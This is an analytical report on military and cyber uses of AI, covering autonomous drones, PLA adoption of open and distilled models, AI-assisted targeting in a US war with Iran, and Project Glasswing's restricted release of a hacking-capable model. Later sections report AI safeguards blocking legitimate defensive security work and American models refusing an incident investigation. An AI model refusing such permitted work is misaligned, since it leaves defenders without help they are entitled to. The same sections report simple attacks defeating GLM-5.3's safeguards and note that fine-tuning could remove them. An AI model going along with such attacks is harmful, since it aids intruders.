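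The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) counts over a million verified drone strikes in the first half of 2026, with the monthly total rising from about 105,800 in January to over 200,000 in June. It does not separate drones with AI guidance from the rest, so the figures don't show how much that guidance contributed. Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that drone contracts over those six months were worth $7.5 billion, double the value a year earlier, so more drones might explain most of the increase.

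The new counts are still hard to reconcile with the old success rates. If each strike used up one drone and only 15% of drones succeeded, June's total would have taken more than 1.3 million drones. That is over five times the number of FPV drones Ukraine's military expected to receive each month in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine has bought more drones since then, and some drop bombs and return for another mission. The success rate may also have risen, but one Ukrainian developer told Euromaidan Press (2025) in September that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling.

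Russia claimed a 77.7% hit rate for its Lancet drone by mid-2024. Ruzic (2026) reports this figure in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* alongside roughly 2,800 strikes that independent trackers had documented. Trackers can count only strikes that someone has published, and units have little reason to publish their misses. Human operators also guided many of the strikes, so even an accurate hit rate would not measure the value of AI.

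Some of Ukraine's long-range drones already use onboard vision to find their way when Russia jams satellite navigation. But Ukrainian officers told researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones against a well-defended site, about 10 typically arrive. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives their cost as $20,000 to $80,000 each, so Ukraine spends $200,000 to $1.2 million on drones for each one that gets through. That could still be much less than the damage costs Russia if the drone sets fire to an oil refinery.

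Defenders have started using drones too. By the end of 2025, Ukraine had large numbers of interceptor drones costing $3,000 to $5,000 each, and President Zelenskyy put their average success rate at 68%, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills*. At that rate, shooting down one attacking drone costs about $4,400 to $7,400 in interceptors. The attacking drone can cost over $100,000, so cheap drones do not necessarily favour the attacker.

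| Drones | Success rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small Ukrainian attack drones | 10–20% without AI guidance, 70–80% with it | Interviews by CSIS |
| One Ukrainian brigade | 20% without, 80% with | The manufacturer |
| Russian Lancets, to mid-2024 | 77.7% | Russia |
| Ukrainian long-range drones against well-defended sites | About 7–10% | Ukrainian officers |
| Ukrainian interceptors, 2025 | 68% | President Zelenskyy |

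Each of these figures comes from one of the armies or from a company selling to it.

### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that no pilot had been guiding it. They believed that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that it then picked its exact target, probably propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Bondar said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

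Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that investigators found cameras but no antennas on the drones, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting, which makes a live pilot very unlikely. But a drone flying to preset coordinates does not need a pilot either, so the claim that these drones chose their own targets depends on the software. Ukrainian experts said they could read the software because Russia had not encrypted it, and that it showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but only Ukrainian experts appear to have examined the code.

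If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone had only narrow autonomy, because people had chosen the place and the type of object. It hit a wall and failed at its task. Other drones in these tests did not explode.

Ukraine may have been the first to kill people with drones that select their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a 2024 test in which ten drones, sent towards the front near Bakhmut to destroy whatever they found, killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer called the test a one-off. Ukraine's former defence minister says the country has since tested drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody had reported any deaths from those tests by August 2026.

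In April 2026 a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*) that existing systems had "task-level autonomy", such as following a target or guiding the final approach. But the trials are getting larger. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She also cites a Ukrainian analyst, Ivan Luzghin, who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. He believes Russia is using the city as a test range, because daylight helps it calibrate cameras and residents' videos show where the drones hit. That is an inference about Russia's motives, but it would explain why Russia flies these drones by day even though they do better at night.

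Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). The founder of The Fourth Law, who wants full autonomy more than most, was more cautious. He told the Kyiv Independent that he thought single demonstrations were already feasible but mass deployment was still far off.

### Does scarcity make armies better at this?

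Ruzic, a defence analyst writing for the US Army War College, attributes these cases to constraints that pushed Russia into choices rich armies avoid. Russia accepted technical risk, tested its weapons in combat and put speed and low cost ahead of perfection. The Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and its makers respond to operators' complaints within weeks. Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment because they try to eliminate risk first.

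Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that no country could copy in peacetime. Civilians raise money for a unit's specific needs within days, a government programme moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and software engineers work close to the units that use their products. He says this unusual capacity to adopt technology depends on a threat to the nation's existence.

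His argument is narrower than its title suggests. He distinguishes operational pressure, which forces an army to be quick and economical, from a shortage of parts or talent, which can make its weapons worse. He acknowledges that Russia's supply problems led to workarounds and lower quality. Russia also avoided what might have been the most important constraint, because the Lancet processed images on a smuggled American computer. Ukraine had wealthy backers, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who funded a Ukrainian AI drone called Bumblebee. It had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, and Russian analysts who examined captured ones said their components were of the highest quality.

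Other Russian drone projects failed under the same wartime pressure as the Lancet's makers faced. The Institute for the Study of War describes a drone centre that Russia's defence ministry set up with a volunteer battalion in occupied Donetsk. The centre reportedly produced cheap, ineffective drones that Ukrainian jamming easily defeated. Counting only the designs that survived overstates how productive that pressure was.

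Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by *cost per effect*, the total cost divided by confirmed results. In his example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one costs a tenth of that. This tenfold difference depends on the munition never missing. At a 10% success rate, the two would cost the same per target. Reapers can also gather intelligence and keep flying after destroying 100 targets.

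Justin Bronk of RUSI draws nearly the opposite lesson from the war, that NATO should not copy Ukraine's reliance on drones. UK Defence Journal's *New paper warns NATO against replacing firepower with drones* quotes him as saying that only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets, and that Ukraine relies on them out of necessity. Both positions are consistent with fast adaptation being valuable. Whether mass-produced drones are the best use of it depends on what else an army can afford, and most followers cannot afford much else.

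Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army makes a related argument for the Modern War Institute. He thinks that because AI ideas now spread between countries in weeks, the advantage goes to whoever fields them fastest on hardware that works on the battlefield. A unit that cannot connect to an American data centre cannot use a model that runs there, however good the model is.

### Iran, armed groups and cartels

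Iran's clearest contribution is its Shahed drone design. Russia fires large numbers of long-range drones based on it. A Ukrainian military official says Russia has field-tested a version with an Nvidia computer that can identify targets by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The reported test was Russia's, so it is weak evidence of what Iran's own forces can do with AI, and even weaker evidence of what the groups Iran arms can do.

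Armed groups have used commercial drones for about a decade. Islamic State fighters dropped small explosives from hobby drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican cartels have since attacked rivals and police in a similar way. The Houthis in Yemen have flown Iranian-designed drones over much longer distances. None of this requires AI, because either a person steers the drone by video or an autopilot flies it to a fixed location.

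Well-documented cases of AI guidance are much harder to find among groups outside state armies. A likely reason is that most of these groups don't need it yet. Few police forces jam radio links as heavily as Russia does, so a plain drone with a competent pilot will often get through. If more police forces start jamming, demand for automation should grow as it did in Ukraine. Price is unlikely to explain the shortage of cases, since the add-ons used in Ukraine cost less than the drones that carry them.

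Outsiders might also be slow to notice. Ukraine dismantles captured drones and publishes a list of the foreign parts it finds, and journalists check some of its claims. Few governments fighting cartels or militias examine wreckage as publicly.

Such groups plainly lack the organisation needed for a long campaign. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has reportedly carried out most of Ukraine's successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, told Bondar that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages before each mission. Analysts he has never met draw it up from satellite images, radar data and information about air defences. A militia could buy a similar aircraft without being able to produce such a plan. Even with a plan, a person usually steers the final approach.

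### What has held drone makers back

Russia and Ukraine both depend on foreign parts. Russia still gets them despite sanctions, while China has banned the sale of key drone and electronic components to Ukraine. Domestic manufacturers made 96% of the drones Ukraine's forces used in 2024, but they still had to find components. The Institute for the Study of War also reports that Ukraine was short of investment, computing power and people with AI experience in 2025. Bondar warned at the time that Ukraine's AI, which was mostly free and commercial, was nearing its limits and would need much more money to improve.

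Production volume matters because so many drones miss or never arrive. Unlike an army, a small group cannot replace them by the million. Better guidance reduces the number needed, which is one reason it could eventually matter more to a group with fifty drones than to an army with three million.

AI guidance defeats jamming, but countermeasures have also advanced. Russian troops protect vehicles and positions with nets, bars and padding, and train infantry to shoot drones down, according to RUSI research summarised by Unmanned Airspace. These defences can stop a drone even when its guidance works perfectly.

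The hardest problem is recognising objects in a messy landscape. Both armies use decoys and camouflage, so developers must keep retraining their models. Older guidance systems lock on to a patch of the image and lose it when the target passes through shadow or under trees. Newer models cope better, but weather still disrupts them. In a demonstration that the Kyiv Independent attended, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it found the practice target.

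Errors like these limit some users more than others. The Kyiv Independent judged that Ukraine would not soon let its long-range drones pick their own targets, because they spend too long over Russian cities. An attacker who does not mind hitting the wrong people can use the same software now. Local air defence officials say Russia has aimed its test drones in Zaporizhzhia at petrol stations.

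## Armies that build on other people's language models

Much of the work in a military headquarters is reading and writing that language models can help with, such as translating intercepted messages, summarising reports, drafting plans and keeping lists of targets. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the best-documented case of an army trying to use other people's models for this work. China's most capable models come from commercial companies, so the army adapts the models they publish. Its researchers have also used American models.

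Most of the public evidence consists of research papers, which can show that a system did well in a test, and purchase notices, which show that a unit wanted to buy one. There is much less public evidence that soldiers or analysts use such systems in their daily work.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. They made it by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that Meta called this use of Llama unauthorised. But Meta had little power to prevent it, because anyone could download the model.

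The published results were modest. According to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, on two measures called BLEU and ROUGE. Both count how much of the wording in a model's answer matches a reference answer. In its simplest form, ROUGE is

R = matching words / words in the reference answer

If the reference answer is "the brigade has not crossed the river", a model that answers "the brigade has crossed the river" scores 6/7, or 86%, even though its answer is the opposite of the truth. A high score therefore shows that ChatBIT had learned to write like its military sources, but not that an officer could rely on it. The claim that it beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4 appears to come from an estimate of Vicuna's general ability, not from a test of ChatBIT against GPT-4.

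Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, dismissed ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning for a narrow skill can work with very little data, as Gudibande and colleagues found. The records could well have taught ChatBIT military vocabulary without making it a good planner.

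ChatBIT's makers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They hoped to extend it to planning and command decisions, but Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* reports that they considered current language models unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence because the models produce fabricated information.

### What the army has asked to buy

Chinese companies now publish much better models than the early Llama, and the PLA's purchase notices name them. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, draw on thousands of notices from three years. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes others from a US congressional investigation. Together they include:

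| Date | What the PLA asked for | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, to adapt locally | GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
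| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Tools for building software and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |

The May 2026 project shows that open models suit an army because a unit can run them on an isolated network, without sending secrets to the developer or depending on its permission.

It is hard to tell how much buying followed. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement notices naming DeepSeek over six months. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even 50 notices would be one in 90,000. Secret purchases would not appear there, but the public record looks more like experimentation than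 a wholesale change.

Cheung and Lau report that private firms won most of the DeepSeek work, and that one of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan for AI hardware. A contract is better evidence than a notice, but it doesn't show that the buyer uses the servers well.

McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, but they acknowledge that notices cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. The congressional investigators found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

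### What it appears to use

The best evidence of actual use concerns routine work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025) described the PLA in March 2025 as openly using DeepSeek for non-combat work. A senior designer of Chinese fighter jets has said that his team uses it for research. A Chinese defence contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based intelligence tool for analysing public sources. Recorded Future thinks the PLA is probably using DeepSeek this way, but warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate.

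Claims about battlefield performance are weaker still. A Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025) included a claim that AI had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure whether the assessments were correct. Reuters also could not confirm that all the products it had found in papers, patents and tenders existed.

Researchers writing in a Chinese aerospace journal argued that DeepSeek was small enough to run on drones. Other Chinese military researchers were more sceptical, noting that DeepSeek's full R1 model was too large for small vehicles, that the company's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and that many tests had used too few samples to support firm conclusions.

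### Psychological warfare against Taiwan

CNAS reports that PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. The company is probably GoLaxy. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that leaked GoLaxy documents list a PLA psychological-warfare unit as a client, and SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* includes DeepSeek among the company's tools.

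A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. In documents published by Vanderbilt University as *The GoLaxy Documents*, the company describes collecting data on individuals and targeting them with propaganda.

The GoLaxy case is the closest public evidence of a PLA combat unit using a language model, but it includes no measurement of success. The documents contain GoLaxy's claims about its own products, and precisely targeted messages may still fail to persuade anyone. A Taiwanese official told reporters that GoLaxy's work had already contributed to disinformation and deepfakes during the 2024 elections, according to Taipei Times (2025). Taiwan voted in January 2024, a year before DeepSeek released R1, so if the official is right,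 GoLaxy did that work without R1.

The data may matter more than the model, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models but few could assemble GoLaxy's database. The Online Citizen reports that it holds roughly 23 million household registration records, about equal to Taiwan's population, and profiles of 75 political parties and 24,000 civic organisations. *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that commercial models also contain personal data from their training text, which armies could use for surveillance and targeting. For a campaign against Taiwan, though, a purpose-built database is surely more useful than fragments of personal data from a general model.

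### Distilling American models for military use

Cheung (2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Reuters checked those papers and added about two dozen cases in an investigation republished by MyJoyOnline.

The clearest result comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a tool to summarise software code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries, then used these to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. This was a success on a narrow task, but GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, three years before the paper appeared.

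Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to generate training data for software that classifies social media posts. They proposed using the software for monitoring and content moderation. Other military researchers distilled image-recognition models to run on drones and ships, and at least one team tested its distilled model in simulated naval operations. None of these papers shows that a system was fielded.

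Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers show a minimum of what the PLA can do now. But open models have also made some of the work they describe unnecessary. A unit that wants GPT-3.5's coding ability on a closed network no longer needs to distil it, because it can download a far better model. Cheung considers distilling Western models important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

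### The United States in Iran

The US military has direct access to frontier models. Anthropic was the first company to put one on classified government networks, under a $200 million contract from July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) says the US military has used frontier AI on a larger scale in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, than in any earlier war.

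The main system was Maven, made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets, and it reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Whether people can check targets at that pace depends on how many people there are. If reviewing each of T targets takes m minutes and the work must finish in H hours, the number of reviewers on duty at any moment must be

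N = T × m / (60 × H)

Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day would take about 21 reviewers working around the clock, which a large headquarters could find. With only four, each target would get less than six minutes. However fast the software produces possible targets, commanders decide how carefully people examine them. Staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war, so the daily figure doesn't show how much time Maven saved.

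One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

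If the officials are right, the causes lay mostly in the data and in how people used the system. With only outdated records, a more capable model would not have identified a building that had since become a school. It might have flagged a conflict between an old record and a newer image if someone had given it both, but staff who ignored other warnings might have ignored that one too.

The comparison with China suggests, but cannot prove, that data, staff practice and command systems are the main limits. American forces had a better model and more recent combat experience than the PLA, and both may have contributed to their speed in Iran. A proper test would compare a frontier model with one six months older in the same command system, with the same staff, but neither army has published such a test.

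### How much a few months matter

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless" to an army, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. He thinks the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning a prototype into a system that people trust.

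The argument depends on how slow the army is. If a follower's model lags by L months and its army then needs A months to put a new capability to use, the lag's share of the total delay is

L / (L + A)

If the models available to an army are four months behind the frontier and the army takes three years to absorb them, the lag accounts for 10% of the total delay. If absorption takes six months, the lag accounts for 40%. An army that has already connected its data and trained its staff might switch to a better model within weeks, so the lag should matter more as armies get better at using AI.

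Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, partly disagrees with The Cipher Brief. He argues that American military superiority now comes from having the best models, and he wants the Pentagon to get new ones before the public does. But he concedes that access to a frontier model is useless without integration and testing, and that fresh data becomes the main difference between armies once their models are similar.

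The case that a lead of months matters is much stronger in cyber operations. An intelligence service can start using a new model for hacking without retraining an army or refitting aircraft. Successive models can also differ sharply in ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, reliably completed a simulated attack that GPT-5.6 Sol never had. CNAS warns that better Chinese models would speed up intrusions by groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has pre-positioned itself in American critical infrastructure, and make them harder to detect. Even a brief lead can have lasting effects, because an intruder may already be inside a network when the defender's models catch up four months later. The lead matters less against poorly protected networks, since the attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited familiar weaknesses.

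How much an older model limits intelligence analysis depends on the task. For translating documents or sorting reports, a model from last winter is probably good enough. But Recorded Future reports that the PLA is likely worried about foreign services using AI to plant convincing false information. Detecting such forgeries depends on how one side's models compare with the other's, so a lead of a few months could be decisive. Analysts with good independent sources would still have other ways to catch a fake.

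### Countries that can be cut off

A foreign supplier can stop serving a state that buys its AI, which is a more basic problem than lag. Gupta recalls that in 2022, Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service in the area. During the Iran war, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the region at the White House's request.

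In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, one of its suppliers, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI replaced it within hours. A country without its own frontier developers could not count on such a quick replacement, or on being able to challenge the decision in an American court.

Gupta also worries that a supplier could apply pressure in less obvious ways, such as slowing its service or making a model less accurate. The 200-millisecond delay she describes in a targeting system could matter for shooting down a missile, but hardly for staff work, where a language model often takes several seconds to answer. A gradual loss of accuracy would be more dangerous, because the customer might not notice.

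Building a national model removes only part of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. India's national programme has installed over 38,000 AI chips, all foreign, and 90% of the country's AI computing runs on American servers, according to Gupta. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI but trains its national models on Nvidia chips. Servers abroad are also exposed to attack. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

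Gupta understates how well open models protect an army from being cut off by suppliers. No supplier can withdraw a model the army has already downloaded, and the chips the army already owns will keep running if sales stop. The army would lose access to new chips and the newest closed models, and that loss would matter more each year.

An army would also have to choose whose open model to trust. The strongest is Chinese, and running it offline keeps the army's secrets from the developer but does not rule out flaws hidden in the model. An army that accepted only American open models would have been about six months behind the frontier when Amazon released Ergo in December, roughly twice the lag of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. For staff work, that lag may be acceptable in exchange for a model that nobody else can switch off.

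## Project Glasswing and the value of a head start

A lead of a few months may matter little for military paperwork, but people who defend computer networks can use it to repair software before attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Project Glasswing. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and, because of the model's hacking ability, gave access only to about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain widely used software. The programme is the best test so far of how much a head start helps.

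### Why delay what will happen anyway

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. Anthropic also expected other companies to build similar models soon. Its progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic could therefore hope only to delay attackers, and the value of the delay would depend on how defenders used it.

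The AI policy researcher Helen Toner had already made the general argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which can focus on a few very large computing projects, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls quickly, so stopping everyone from reaching it means controlling more and more people and machines. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

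Toner instead treats the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. This is similar to a preparation window, but it starts when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Governments and companies can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting better. Many of the preparations she suggests, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a large attack, need no AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

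Toner warns that the buffer may not be long enough. For example, she says a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai's later post-training had a similar effect on GLM-5.2.

### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By July, the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of only some partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

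Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It publishes a running count of the results, which the security company VulnCheck has tracked:

| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Marked as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

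VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure". But most of these possible flaws had never reached the maintainers who could fix them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported about 5,100 distinct flaws to maintainers by November, and that they had fixed about 4% of those.

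The true share of reported flaws that have been fixed is probably higher. The count rose by only 15 in the 55 days before 2 November, and at that rate the remaining flaws would take almost 50 years to fix. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in public vulnerability records to Anthropic, twice the number Anthropic lists as fixed, and software makers often publish such an entry when they release a fix. Anthropic says it may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. Even 1,000 fixes, however, would leave four in five of the reported flaws unfixed.

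The main obstacle was a shortage of people. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and some maintainers had already asked it in May to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws and so leaves out the slowest cases.

In October Anthropic launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan, which shifts the work of checking the results from Anthropic to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34 of them. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on the rest. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, so the service may do better on other programs, but maintainers still have to read every false report.

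Companies repairing their own code moved much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers that used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model. In three weeks the tool helped patch more than 2,100 flaws, nearly ten times the number of open-source fixes Anthropic had recorded after seven months. Having the authority and staff to change the code seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

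### Was Mythos Preview worth restricting?

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that restricting Mythos would have achieved little if older models could do largely the same things. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, argued in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that they could. He called it "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

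In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and came to a more mixed conclusion. It found a large jump in exploit writing but could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so defenders may have found more because they searched more. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

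This is a stronger argument for restricting the model than for choosing it as the defenders' tool. Anthropic withheld exploit writing, the skill attackers most clearly lacked. Defenders could have done much of the searching for vulnerabilities with models already on sale, if someone had paid for it. The restricted model did raise fewer false alarms, which was valuable when people's time was the scarcest resource.

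By late June, some thought the question no longer mattered. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on Lawfare, Uren (2026) argued that everyday hacking no longer needed a frontier model. His example was a young man in Addis Ababa who did not seem very skilled but had broken into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thought the man could have done the same with an open model on his own computer. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to concentrate on protecting their systems.

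Uren was right about everyday hacking, as the autumn attacks on familiar weaknesses showed. But when he wrote, the strongest open models scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and GLM-5.3 was still two months away. His advice to strengthen defences is close to Toner's, and they differ mainly on whether a delay of a few months is worth the effort.

### Defenders without access

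In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic had announced no partners from outside the United States, according to Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank. When Anthropic proposed expanding the programme from about 50 organisations to 120, the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments operator. A Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume early access to every frontier model.

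In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, the Cloud Security Alliance reports. By then, the first partners had already had the model for about two months.

Critics can fairly say that Glasswing mainly favoured large firms, since they had the model and the staff to act on its findings. Anthropic argues that these firms' products protect everyone else. A small bank in Germany benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, provided it installs the update. But it gains nothing for software it wrote itself or bought from a local supplier outside the programme.

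Safeguards can also block defenders. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. In a test of simulated attacks, its safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on every task for customers without vetting, and on 46 of 50 tasks at the level meant for defensive work. Some defenders have turned to open models instead. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused its requests.

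### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights gave some defenders a head start too. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that only selected partners and verified users would get the model's most sensitive security functions at first. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the core of the Linux operating system, and it offered free-standing scans to open-source maintainers.

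Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's two-week delay accounted for about a tenth of that time. Anthropic's average for patching one serious flaw was also two weeks, so the delay left users almost no time to install a patch. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. Its licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

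Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple attacks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for a competitor, but fine-tuning could probably have removed the safeguards even if these attacks had failed.

The head start still partly held on a broader measure, Epoch AI's hacking index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier was on that index six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. The 143 days are therefore best read as the head start in exploit writing, and the lead in other hacking skills may have lasted longer.

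### Repair time against lag

Defenders remove a flaw in time if they finish every stage of the repair before followers have a model that can exploit it. That requires

f + w + u < L

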